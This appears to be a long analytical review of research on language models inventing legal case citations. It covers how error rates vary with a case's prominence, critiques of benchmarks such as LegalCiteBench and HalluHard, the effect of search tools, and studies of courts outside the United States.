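*HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, reports hallucination rates on legal cases of 53 percent for GPT-5, 46 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 45 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Its questions differ from those of Dahl and colleagues, so these figures can't be compared with GPT-4's 58 percent to measure progress. Models newer than those of 2023 clearly still hallucinate about case law, but the averages aren't broken down by prominence, so they don't show which cases are affected. An informal experiment, *LLM Hallucinations* (2025), compares answers about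 the Supreme Court's 2025 cases with and without a search tool. These cases fall near or after the training cutoff, so even a landmark case may be missing from a model's memory.

Current models may have learned enough about obscure cases to narrow the gap in accuracy between obscure and prominent ones. Or the gap may be much the same, but with models abstaining where they once gave false answers, as GPT-4 had already begun to do with district court citations. Dahl and colleagues released their questions and the models' answers, so rerunning the test on current models would take fairly little effort. To distinguish these possibilities, the rerun would have to count abstentions separately from false answers and show how accuracy varies with prominence for each task.

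## The cases models cite when they draft legal documents

Dahl and colleagues chose the cases they tested models on. Someone who asks a model to write a brief usually supplies only the facts and leaves the model to choose the cases, so it can rely on decisions it can recall well. Nobody notices if it leaves out an obscure case, whereas an abstention in a direct test appears in the results.

A model should therefore look more accurate when it chooses its own cases, and the figures for GPT-3.5 suggest that the effect is large. When Dahl and colleagues named a Supreme Court case and asked for its citation, GPT-3.5 gave a false one 64 percent of the time. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found that about 25 percent of GPT-3.5's citations were false when it drafted legal documents and chose the cases itself. The two tests used different prompts and scoring rules,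 so the difference between the two rates is only a rough measure of the effect.

### Eight versions of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues collected court filings that contained AI-invented citations and reconstructed 92 prompts that could have produced them. One prompt is a request for an objection on behalf of a woman after a magistrate judge recommended against excusing her from court fees. It includes her family's finances, her lawsuit's claim that state officials violated her constitutional rights, and an instruction to cite relevant cases. An obvious choice is Adkins v. DuPont, in which the Supreme Court held in 1948 that people need not be completely destitute to qualify for a fee waiver. But a full objection needs more than one case, preferably including recent ones from the right region, and few decisions about court fees are famous.

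The eight models range from a GPT-3.5 version of November 2023 to GPT-5.1 of November 2025. Each was at some point the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so people without lawyers probably used them. The models produced over 8,000 citations in total, or about 11 per document. Liu and colleagues checked these in CourtListener, a free database of American opinions, and in Westlaw, a subscription database. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the volume and page number belonged to a case with a different name. For example, one model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but that page belongs to Malcolm v. National Gypsum.

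A real case with a correct citation passes this test even if the document misstates the case's holding, so the rates are lower bounds on how often the documents misled a reader about a case. Liu and colleagues describe no search tool in this experiment, so the documents appear to have been drafted without one. People who used ChatGPT with web search may have had different results.

The hallucination rate fell from about 25 percent for GPT-3.5 to 1.23 percent for the best GPT-4o version of 2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1. With about a thousand citations per model on average, 1.23 percent is only about a dozen invented citations, but the difference between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o is statistically significant (p = 0.001). All eight models come from one company, and none is current.

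For someone filing a document, the chance that it contains any invented citation matters more than the rate per citation. If errors were independent, a document with 11 citations would have a 13 percent chance of containing at least one invented citation at GPT-4o's best rate and a 53 percent chance at GPT-5.1's. Errors probably cluster in documents on difficult subjects, which would make the real chances lower, but the newer models put more citations into each document than the older ones, which raises the chances.

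### Famous cases and invented ones

A model's overall hallucination rate depends on which cases it cites as well as on how well it remembers them. Suppose that a model gets 1 percent of its citations to landmark cases wrong and 10 percent of its citations to obscure ones. If 90 percent of its citations are to landmarks, its overall rate is

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 1.9\%$$

If only 40 percent are to landmarks, the rate is

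$$0.4 \times 1\% + 0.6 \times 10\% = 6.4\%$$

The model recalls landmark and obscure cases equally well in both scenarios, but its error rate is more than three times higher in the second.

The real data do not fit the explanation that models began to err more because they moved on to more obscure cases, even though the hypothetical rates above resemble the real ones for GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. Liu and colleagues also looked up how often other decisions had cited the cases that the models named. The median was over 500 citations for GPT-3.5, which named the most famous cases and invented the most. It was as low as 105 for GPT-4o, which invented the least. Obscurity does not readily explain the rise between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 either, because Liu and colleagues describe GPT-4o as the model that drew on the widest range of cases. A greater readiness to guess could have caused the rise, but the experiment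 did not test for that.

Better memory probably explains the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. A model that recalls far more cases can cite more obscure ones and still make fewer mistakes.

The medians may also be misleading, because an invented case has no citation count. Liu and colleagues do not state whether they left invented cases out of the medians or counted them as zero. If they left them out, the medians cover only the real cases each model cited, and a model with poor recall would appear to favor famous cases even if it didn't. The table shows a hypothetical example in which two models each try to cite 60 landmark cases and 40 obscure ones.

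| | Weak memory | Strong memory |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on landmark cases | 2% | 0.2% |
| Error rate on obscure cases | 60% | 3% |
| Hallucinated citations overall | 25% | 1.3% |
| Share of landmarks among the real cases cited | 79% | 61% |

The overall rates are close to those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Both models in this example tried to cite the same mix of famous and obscure cases, but most of the weaker model's attempts to cite obscure cases produced inventions, so the real cases it cited are mostly landmarks. That model invents cases far more often when it tries to cite obscure ones than famous ones, but a reader who saw only the last two rows might conclude that citing famous cases leads to more hallucinations.

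If Liu and colleagues instead counted invented cases as zero, the real cases GPT-3.5 cited were even more prominent than the median suggests. A quarter of the values would be zero, so a median above 500 would mean that at least two-thirds of the real cases had more than 500 citations. Mismatched citations are a problem under both methods, because a citation that pairs one case's name with another's page number could have been given either case's count.

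A median of 500 citations does not show that the cases were widely taught and discussed, either, though Liu and colleagues call them widely known landmark cases. HeinOnline's list shows that courts can cite a procedural ruling far more often than that without making it famous.

The drafting experiment does not report hallucination rates by prominence, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the gradient that Dahl and colleagues found with direct questions. Such rates would be hard to calculate because the prominence of a nonexistent case cannot be measured. A better test would compare hallucination rates on legal questions whose leading cases are famous with rates on questions whose leading cases are all obscure.

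### Recovering the cases a court relied on

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) comes closer to such a test because each of its questions has a fixed list of correct cases. Chen and colleagues took 1,000 American state and federal court opinions from the past decade and had language models turn each one into short questions of the kind a lawyer might ask a colleague. The correct answer is the list of cases the court cited. In a second version, the model gets two to four of those cases and has to name the rest. They tested 21 models on both versions, without a search tool.

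No model scored above 7 out of 100 on either task. The best, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, scored 6.80 on the first and 6.35 on the second. Larger models did better. On the first task, Meta's Llama models scored 0.28 with 1 billion parameters, 0.75 with 3 billion, 1.47 with 8 billion and 3.82 with 70 billion. Chen and colleagues call the gains from scale limited, which is fair in absolute terms, although the largest of these models scored more than thirteen times as high as the smallest.

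The scores are low partly because the scoring is strict. It uses the F1 measure, which penalises both missing citations and extra ones:

$$F_1 = 100 \times \frac{2 \times \text{matches}}{\text{citations given} + \text{citations on the list}}$$

In one question, New Jersey has charged a car passenger after a warrantless search. The court's list has at least 13 citations, ten to New Jersey decisions and three to US Supreme Court decisions, including Terry v. Ohio, the landmark ruling on stopping and frisking suspects. A model that named only those three Supreme Court cases, with correct citations, would score at most 100 × 6/16 = 37.5, even though its answer would contain no false statements and a lawyer might find it useful.

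The matching rule compares reporter citations, not case names, but several publishers print Supreme Court decisions, each with its own volume and page numbers. Another question, about a drug conviction in New Hampshire, has "135 S. Ct. 1609" on its list, which is Rodriguez v. United States. A model that gave the official citation, 575 U.S. 348, would get no credit for naming the right case. The question asks whether the evidence proved an intent to sell drugs, whereas Rodriguez concerns how long the police may prolong a traffic stop. The New Hampshire court presumably cited it on a different issue in the same appeal, so a model had little reason to mention it.

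The scores also depend on which model does the grading. GPT-4o-mini graded the main results. For a smaller experiment on the same two tasks, Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-32B instead, and Qwen3-14B's score fell from between 2.5 and 6.3 to about 0.1. The scores of two other models fell to zero after rounding. Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the two graders' results, and differences of a few points between models in the main results therefore mean little. A DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.06 on the first task and 4.54 on the second, a gap that memory is unlikely to explain. The second task includes some of the court's citations in the question, and the grader may have credited models for repeating them.

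Chen and colleagues also report a misleading answer rate, which is meant to show how often a model that fails does so by naming specific cases instead of abstaining:

$$\text{MAR} = \frac{\text{answers scoring 40 or less that name a case or citation}}{\text{all answers scoring 40 or less}}$$

The rate covers the two citation tasks and a case-matching task. It exceeded 94 percent for 20 of the 21 models and was 89 percent for the other, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. This is strong evidence that the models rarely abstained, but it is not a hallucination rate, because the answer that correctly named the three Supreme Court cases scores below 40 and would count as misleading. Reviewers sorted a sample of the citations that were not on the courts' lists into invented cases, garbled citations, irrelevant real cases and relevant real cases, but Chen and colleagues do not report how many fell into each group.

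In another test, three small models were told not to guess if they were unsure of a citation. The misleading answer rate fell from 100 to 63 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90 to 70 percent for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100 to 98 percent for Mistral 7B. The instruction made two of the models abstain more often, but none of the three gave more correct citations, so it lowered the two models' hallucinations much more than their errors.

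Chen and colleagues do not split any of these results by prominence, but a researcher could do so by looking up how often other decisions cite each case on a court's list and checking whether each model named it. If models named Terry much more often than the ten New Jersey decisions, that would show a prominence gradient in drafting without the problem of ranking cases that do not exist. Some of the gradient would reflect selection rather than recall, since a model that can recall a New Jersey decision might still cite Terry instead.

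### A tiny model that beats large ones

The case-matching task removes the names, places and dates from a real case, describes the facts as a lawyer's current problem and asks for similar precedents. The model gets full marks if it names the case behind the description. The results are strange:

| Model | Case-matching score | Score on the first citation task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 74.0 | 1.8 |
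| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 55.5 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.4 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.6 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.8 | 3.8 |

A model with 1.5 billion parameters is very unlikely to have memorised more cases than models many times its size, even though it seems to recognise obscure state court decisions better than they do.

The marking scheme explains much of this. The grader awards 5 points for the right case, 3 for a related case, 2 for a wrong case and 0 for no answer. Chen and colleagues multiply the points by 20 to get a score out of 100, so a model that always named a wrong case would score 40. Most of the 21 models scored between 34 and 44, so they may have recognised almost none of the cases. A model that recognised a few cases and declined to answer the rest would score far lower than one that always guessed wrong.

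The small DeepSeek models' scores of over 50 need a further explanation. If every answer was either right or wrong, the smallest model would have had to identify 22 percent of the cases exactly to score 53.4, which is not believable for a model that could recall almost no citations. It could reach the same score without identifying any case if the grader marked two-thirds of its answers as related. These models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the test cut most models off after 400 tokens. The grader may have marked unfinished discussions of the right area of law as related cases, but Chen and colleagues do not publish the breakdown of marks needed to check this. GPT-5-mini's score of 74 may partly reflect real recognition, but the same doubts apply to it.

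Similar problems affect their conclusion that models are better at checking citations than at producing them. In one checking task, a paragraph contains a citation that is either correct or slightly altered. A model that always replied "no error" would get 100 for the correct paragraphs and 20 for the altered ones, or 60 overall if there were equal numbers of each. Only one of the 21 models scored above 60. In another task, the model has to say whether a cited case supports a principle and, if not, name the case that does. In the published example, the first sentence of the question names the right case. Mistral 7B's score of 96 on this task shows that it could read the question, but it may not have remembered the case.

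### Whether search removes the gradient

Search should reduce the advantage of famous cases if the model finds the right opinion and reads it correctly. No published test of search tools on legal cases reports results by how prominent the case is, so the evidence is indirect.

Search has not eliminated hallucinations. In 2024, AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of test questions, even though they retrieve documents from the companies' legal databases before answering. Those figures include answers that cited a real source that did not support the claim. The products tested are now two years old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

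*HalluHard* tested newer models with and without web search. Most of its legal questions come from the 2024 test of commercial tools, and the rest follow the style of California bar examinations. Each conversation has three rounds, and the models must give a source for every legal claim. An automatic grader then searches the web for each source and reads it. A claim counts as hallucinated if any detail of its citation is wrong or the source does not fully support it. The table compares the legal questions with questions about scientific research.

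| Hallucinated claims (%) | Legal, no search | Legal, search | Research, no search | Research, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 33.5 | 35.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 33.0 | 84.0 | 29.6 |

Search helped both models a great deal with research questions. On legal questions it helped Claude Opus 4.5 moderately and GPT-5.2 not at all. The small rise for GPT-5.2 is probably noise, since its legal score also moved between 26 and 34 percent when the researchers changed only the amount of reasoning. Search may add less on legal questions because models already know the well-established rules that bar examinations test. If so, most of the remaining errors may concern what an opinion says rather than whether it exists. *HalluHard* reports these two kinds of error separately for the research questions, where search reduced GPT-5.2's false references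 from 28 to 6 percent but left about half of its claims without full support in the source.

Half of the research questions in *HalluHard* draw on obscure papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half on well-known papers with more than 1,000. *HalluHard* doesn't report separate results for the two halves, so these questions don't show how prominence affects hallucination. In a separate set of short questions, the models hallucinated more on obscure papers and artworks than on invented ones. This suggests that slight familiarity with an item can lead to more hallucination than none, but it doesn't show how obscure items compare with famous ones.

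Graders that rely on web search can also make models seem less accurate on obscure cases than they are. In one example from *HalluHard*, the grader rejected a correct citation to a 2003 appeals court decision because it could not confirm the volume and page number online. It would probably not have that trouble with Brown v. Board of Education, whose citation appears on many web pages. A human reviewer who checked 100 of the grader's judgments on legal references agreed with 94 percent of them on whether the reference was genuine and 86 percent on whether it supported the claim. If the grader's errors fall mostly on obscure cases, a breakdown by prominence would overstate how much worse models do on those cases.

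Besides the drafting experiment, Liu and colleagues built an automatic citation checker and tested it on excerpts from real appeal briefs, half of which they had altered to contain false citations, quotations or holdings. The checker gives a model access to CourtListener and web search and lets it take up to 30 steps per excerpt. With GPT-5, it found every nonexistent case and every mismatched name, 95 percent of altered quotations and 83 percent of false descriptions of a case, but only 53 percent of wrong page references. Only 41 percent of the passages it flagged were wrong. A different system, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, found fewer of the errors, but 76 percent of the passages it flagged were wrong.

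Many of the false alarms concerned cases that the checker could not find. CourtListener had no record of about a tenth of the citations in the original briefs, mostly because they used Westlaw's or LexisNexis's own numbering. Of the 132 correct citations of this kind in the test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66 percent as hallucinations, GPT-5 flagged 25 percent and Claude Code about 11 percent. The weaker models seem to have treated a missing record as proof that the case did not exist. Page references were also harder to check because a fifth of the opinions that the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

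Liu and colleagues do not report the checker's accuracy by prominence. They show only that the altered and unaltered cases had similar citation counts, so a checker could not succeed just by trusting famous names. Still, the paywall probably affects obscure decisions most. Anyone can read a Supreme Court opinion on the Court's website, but an unpublished district court ruling may be available only to subscribers. Even with search, a model's accuracy may therefore depend on prominence, because famous cases are easier to find and confirm as well as to remember.

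The checker's test set includes 300 descriptions of holdings from Dahl and colleagues' study, each about a different case. By that study's contradiction test, 115 of them were consistent and so counted as free of hallucination. Liu and colleagues checked the descriptions against the opinions on Westlaw and confirmed only 42, even though they had favoured consistent answers when they chose the sample. At least 73 of the 115 consistent answers were therefore false. The contradiction rates for holdings greatly understate how often the 2023 models were wrong.

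### Invented rulings in court

Courts have found AI-invented citations in filings since at least 2023, when a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers in Mata v. Avianca for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. By early 2026, Liu and colleagues had identified over 1,000 filings with invented citations, combining their own research with a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. Lawyers submitted some of these filings, and people representing themselves submitted a growing share.

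Some of these filings misquote real landmark cases. In Harris v. Take-Two Interactive, a 2025 case in Colorado, the plaintiff cited the Supreme Court's 1991 decision in Chambers v. NASCO for the courts' power to punish litigants who act in bad faith. The citation is correct and Chambers does recognise that power, but the sentence the plaintiff quoted is not in the opinion. Liu and colleagues would have counted this citation as correct in their drafting experiment.

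Other filings cite decisions that never existed. In a Nevada case from the same year, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". Both names belong to parties in well-known Supreme Court cases: Graham v. Connor, on police use of force, and Committee for Public Education v. Nyquist, on aid to religious schools. A model generating likely names for a constitutional case could easily have combined them, though the citation doesn't prove that this happened.

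These filings show that invented rulings reach the courts, but they can't show how often models invent them, because nobody knows how many filings people have drafted with AI or how many citations those filings contain. The number of court cases can't replace those figures. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, give a figure of 633,000 civil cases pending in the federal courts in 2025, but each case can produce dozens of filings, and the count of 1,000 also includes state courts and earlier years. That count has grown steadily, which might be because more people use AI, because models put more citations into each document, or because judges and opposing lawyers now look for invented ones.

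The known filings are also the ones in which somebody noticed the error, and a case's prominence probably affects whether anyone does. A judge who knows Chambers well may readily spot a false description of it, while a false description of an obscure ruling may pass unless someone looks it up. But lawyers may not check a quotation from a famous case, and an unfamiliar name can prompt a search that finds nothing. Without knowing which effect is stronger, one cannot infer from the filings whether models invent more about landmark cases or obscure ones.

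People also write false citations. Liu and colleagues mention a made-up citation in a 2009 case, long before chatbots. Their checker also found more than ten mistakes in briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021, including a reference to volume 216 of the *Federal Reporter* instead of volume 276. In the drafting experiment, this kind of mistake would have counted as a hallucination if the cited page belonged to another case. Checking every citation in a random sample of filings from before and after chatbots arrived would show how much the error rate in court documents has risen. It would not show the error rate of any particular model, because careful users remove false citations before they file.

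## Constitutional and supreme courts outside the United States

Much of the legal writing available in English concerns American law, so a model should recall less about foreign courts than about American ones. It should still recall each foreign court's famous decisions best. Some evidence supports the first prediction, though most of it concerns statutes. There is almost no evidence on the second, because none of the studies below compares models' error rates on a court's more and less prominent decisions.

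### The same problem in three cities

Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, took 100 legal problems from Reddit posts and removed any local terms. They asked three models from late 2024 to solve each problem as if it had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The models had to cite a specific section of a law and summarise it, and two lawyers checked the answers against the section's text. The hallucination rate was 45 percent for Los Angeles, 55 percent for London and 61 percent for Sydney. For serious errors alone, the rates were 24, 37 and 46 percent.

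The laws of all three cities are in English, so language can't explain the difference. Curran and colleagues suggest that the web contains more about the law of California, with 39 million people, than about that of New South Wales, with 8 million. Their Sydney results fit this. Answers that cited the Fair Work Act, which covers all of Australia, were wrong 39 percent of the time, as were all 32 that cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which covers only New South Wales. On employment problems, the models did about as well for Sydney as for Los Angeles. But the models may have confused the New South Wales act with the Residential Tenancies Acts of several other Australian states and Canadian provinces, which have different section numbers.

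The study is good evidence that knowledge of statutes varies by place, but it provides very little evidence about case law because only 1.4 percent of the answers cited a court decision.

### Statutes and precedents in the Japanese bar exam

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) compared the two kinds of source directly. They gave three models 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams, covering seven subjects, including the Constitution. Each model answered every question three times: with the question alone, with sample answers added, and with both sample answers and the text of relevant statutes. This produced 189 answers.

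A law school graduate then marked every mention of a law or precedent and labelled it as a hallucination or not. A bare name or number counted as a hallucination if it did not match a real law or precedent, and a quotation counted if it contradicted its source. Of 441 mentions of precedents, 295 (66.9 percent) were hallucinations, compared with 381 of 2,575 mentions of laws (14.8 percent). Nobody labelled the answers a second time, so the consistency of the labels is unknown.

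One model dominates the totals. The table pools laws and precedents, because Choi and colleagues do not report them separately for each model.

| Model | Mentions per answer | Hallucinated mentions (%) | Range across the three prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 28.7 | 29.8 | 22.8–34.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 12.7 | 11.5 | 5.1–17.6 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 11.0 | 10.2–11.7 |

OpenAI's o3 made 60 percent of all mentions and 80 percent of the hallucinated ones, so the 66.9 percent figure may describe o3 much better than it describes the other two models.

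The test also favoured laws, since a third of the answers came from prompts that contained the relevant articles, but this explains only part of the gap. The other two prompts produced 1,942 mentions, of which at most 441 were precedents and at least 1,501 were laws. Even if all 381 hallucinated laws came from these two prompts, the hallucination rate for laws would be at most about 25 percent.

Laws are also easier to guess than precedents. The Japanese Constitution has 103 articles, so any number from 1 to 103 refers to a real one. Japanese lawyers usually cite a precedent by its court and date, and a guessed date will seldom match a real judgment. Some of the difference between laws and precedents therefore comes from the form of the citation, not from how well the models remembered the source.

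For the constitutional questions, 20.6 percent of mentions were hallucinations, close to the average of 22.4 percent for all subjects. The constitutional figure combines laws with precedents. The study doesn't record which precedents were famous, so it can't show whether the hallucination rate varied with a precedent's prominence.

### India's leading cases

The Supreme Court of India allows only lawyers who have passed its examination to file cases there. One of the exam's papers, Leading Cases, covers landmark decisions. Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, had three models sit the 2023 paper without a search tool. Five qualified advocates marked the models' answers and those of the top human candidate, without knowing which were which.

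The human candidate averaged 74 marks, compared with 62 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 51 for the much smaller Gemma 3 27B and 46 for DeepSeek R1. Juvekar and colleagues call Gemini's result a statistical tie with the human's, but only one marker gave the two equal marks. The other four gave the human 12 to 18 more marks.

Across the exam, the markers criticised answers that left out controlling precedents, such as Rupa Ashok Hurra v. Ashok Hurra, which governs last-resort petitions against the Supreme Court's own judgments. They also criticised answers that cited Maneka Gandhi v. Union of India, a famous 1978 ruling on personal liberty, without connecting it to the question. A model that recalls famous cases best would make mistakes like these, but two examples are too few to establish a pattern, and both decisions are well known to Indian lawyers.

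Models did much worse in a test on less prominent Indian law. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, Hemrajani (2025) asked five older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, for at least five cases relevant to a customer who found an insect in a restaurant drink. A manual check found that every case they supplied was invented or irrelevant. Hemrajani suggests that the models had seen little Indian case law in training.

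The two Indian studies are weak evidence that models recall landmark constitutional rulings better than consumer disputes, because the second study used older models, a single scenario and a different standard of success. It also did not report how many of the cases were invented and how many were real but irrelevant, and only the invented ones are clear failures of recall.

### What models gain from South Korean precedents

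*Korean Canonical Legal Benchmark* (Oh, Hwang and On, 2025) tested more than 30 models on 283 five-choice questions from the 2024 and 2025 Korean bar exams. Each model answered the questions first from memory and then with the precedents that expert solutions cited, about four per question. The difference between the two scores estimates how much a model's performance suffers from not knowing those precedents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

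| Model | From memory | With precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.1 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5 | 53.9 | 84.2 |
| A.X 4.0 | 49.1 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4o | 43.3 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 40.9 | 74.2 |

Guessing gets 20 percent of these questions right. Corrected for guessing in the same way as the American yes-or-no questions, GPT-5's score was about 42 percent from memory and 80 percent with the precedents. The difference indirectly measures missing recall but probably overestimates it, because a precedent may also contain reasoning that the model would not have produced even if it had recalled the holding.

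A.X 4.0, which a Korean company trained specifically for Korean, scored 8 points higher than Alibaba's Qwen3 when both answered from memory, but 3 points lower when both were given the precedents. This is weak evidence that training on more Korean text improved recall more than reasoning, because the two models differ in many other ways.

South Korea has a Supreme Court and a separate Constitutional Court, but Oh and colleagues don't report results by court or by how well known the precedents are. The gain could therefore come mostly from obscure decisions or be spread evenly.

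### A 2024 test of legal facts

An earlier study, *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues, 2024), tried to cover several countries. It drew 8,920 questions about cases and legislation from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. Eight small open models, all now obsolete, were asked, for example, who wrote a majority opinion or which country a law applied to, and were allowed to answer "I don't know".

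The main comparison was between Mistral-7B and SaulLM, a version of it with extra training on legal documents. Precision, the share of attempted answers that were correct, rose from 63 to 81 percent. But SaulLM abstained on 40 percent of the questions and Mistral on 6 percent. As a share of all questions, false answers fell from 35 to 11 percent and correct answers from 59 to 49 percent. Without the instruction to abstain when unsure, the two models scored 60 and 63 percent. The legal training therefore added few facts but made the model much better at declining questions it would have got wrong.

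El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate much less than Dahl and colleagues reported, because their own scoring accepted wordy answers and alternative names. But their questions were also easier. More than a third asked only for the jurisdiction of a case or law, which a model can often guess from the name.

Questions designed around American opinions may not suit other courts. One example in the prompts names Brian Dickson as the author of the majority opinion in R. v. Morgentaler, the 1988 ruling that struck down Canada's abortion law. The five judges in the majority wrote three separate opinions, so there was no majority opinion. A model that gave the correct answer would lose a mark under such an answer key, even though the case is one of the most famous in Canadian law.

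The study gives no results by country or case prominence. Its questions also leave out many obscure decisions, because most court decisions have no entry in Wikidata.

### One German decision with several labels

How a country names its decisions could affect how well models recall them, even if its courts produced as much text as American ones. In 1958, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled for Erich Lüth, who had called for a boycott of a film by a director of Nazi propaganda. Lawyers know the decision as Lüth. Its official citation is "BVerfGE 7, 198" (volume 7, page 198 of the court's reports), and its docket number is 1 BvR 400/51.

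An American opinion that cites Plessy normally prints the case's name next to the volume and page, so the two often appear together in a model's training data. A German opinion may give only the volume and page, while a newspaper gives only the short name. A model could therefore learn a lot about Lüth from commentary without connecting the case to its citation, "BVerfGE 7, 198".

Obscure decisions are at a greater disadvantage. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (Ringe, 2026) quotes from BVerfGE 11, 89, which concerned whether a Bremen law on leave covered postal workers. Few people discuss that decision, and its citation gives no clue to its subject. German courts also usually remove the names of private parties before publishing a decision, so most decisions never acquire a name like Lüth, whereas in the United States even an obscure case like Crain has one. If numbers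 are harder to remember than names, the prominence gradient could be steeper in Germany.

Asking a model the same questions about Lüth by its short name, its citation and its docket number would show how much the answers depend on the way the case is identified, since the decision's prominence would be the same each time.

Other courts label their decisions differently:

- **Brazil:** the Supreme Federal Tribunal uses a type of case and a number. *ADI*, for example, stands for a direct action for unconstitutionality, according to the list in *Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court* (2024).
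- **Colombia:** the Constitutional Court uses a letter, a number and a year, as in C-355 of 2006, its landmark abortion ruling.
- **Canada and South Africa:** both countries normally use the parties' names.
- **European Court of Human Rights:** the court gives both a name and an application number, as in "Axel Springer AG v. Germany, no. 39954/08".

In civil-law countries such as Germany, Brazil and Colombia, lawyers traditionally rely more on codes and less on earlier rulings than American lawyers do. A decision that later courts seldom repeat gives models less text to learn from. Constitutional courts are a partial exception. Brazil's tribunal issues short statements of law that bind other courts, and *Legal Minds, Algorithmic Decisions* (2024) notes that Italian judges tend to follow their Constitutional Court's reading of a statute even when they don't have to. Models may reproduce these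 frequently repeated rules well but recall little about the cases behind them.

### Tests that supply the text

Much of the research on constitutional and human rights courts abroad doesn't test recall. Ringe gave four models sentences from 28 German constitutional decisions and asked which method of interpretation each sentence used, such as relying on a statute's wording or its history. The models' average F1 scores ranged from 70 to 79 out of 100. Because the sentences were provided, a model could do well even if the decisions weren't in its training data.

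The same applies to *Professor GPT* (Engel and Kruse, 2024), which had GPT write a commentary on freedom of assembly and described the task as summarisation. It also applies to *CALRK-Bench* (2026), a South Korean test. One of its questions asks when a court could have convicted a doctor for performing an abortion, but it also explains how a Constitutional Court ruling changed the law.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct report of a prominence effect outside the United States, but gives no figures for it. The researchers' early experiments showed that models memorise cases, "especially popular ones that have been heavily discussed", so they tested GPT-5.4 only on European Court of Human Rights free-speech cases published since April 2025. Given the facts of each case, the model predicted the outcome correctly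 77 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the prompt. Always predicting a violation would have been correct 77 percent of the time.

### Comparisons still to make

None of these studies gives a separate recall score for the Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, German or South African court. The Indian exam scores cover only landmark cases, and the Japanese and Korean results mix decisions of every level of prominence.

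The simplest way to fill the gap would be to repeat the American questions on a single foreign court. Citation data exist for the German court, so researchers could rank its decisions by PageRank and ask models about famous and obscure ones from the same decade. Researchers could also compare countries by matching decisions from India, South Africa or Canada with American ones that courts have cited about equally often. All of these courts publish in English, so any remaining difference in accuracy would not be due to language.

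Canadian cases could also be used to test how much the language of a question matters, because the Supreme Court of Canada publishes its judgments in both English and French. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) uses a similar design for legislation, asking about the same legal content in Arabic and English. If models answered equally well in both languages about famous Canadian rulings but did worse in French about obscure ones, the effect of a case's prominence would depend on the language of the question.

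## Why cases that appear often in training text are remembered better

None of the legal studies could count how often a case appears in a model's training text, so they cannot show that frequency is why models recall prominent cases better. The evidence for this comes from tests of other facts, such as the birthplaces of poets and the directors of films, and from models that researchers trained themselves.

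### Counting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used models whose developers had published the training data. For each trivia question, a program counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55 percent when about 10,000 did.

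The counts are rough, since only a third of 300 documents checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question. Still, the pairing of subject and answer mattered. Among questions whose subject and answer rarely appeared together, the number of documents that mentioned only the subject did not predict accuracy. If the same is true of court cases, even many articles about a ruling will not help a model name the opinion's author unless they also mention the author.

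People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions aren't harder in themselves. To test the cause directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages, then trained it again after deleting every document relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but barely changed on those that had few, most of which the first model had also got wrong. Because the questions stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the correct answers came from the deleted documents.

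Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and found the same pattern across 14,000 questions. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, models from 6 billion parameters to GPT-3 scored only 15 to 19 percent. Popularity clearly affected accuracy on questions about who directed a film, but not on questions about which country something belongs to, probably because the country can often be guessed from the name. Prominence probably also matters less for legal questions with guessable answers, such as whether the Court affirmed.

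### Whether larger models close the gap

The two 2022 studies disagreed about how much larger models improve on rare facts. Mallen and colleagues found that larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found that they also improved steadily on rare facts, but so slowly that matching human accuracy would take a model with 10^18 parameters, millions of times larger than any in their study.

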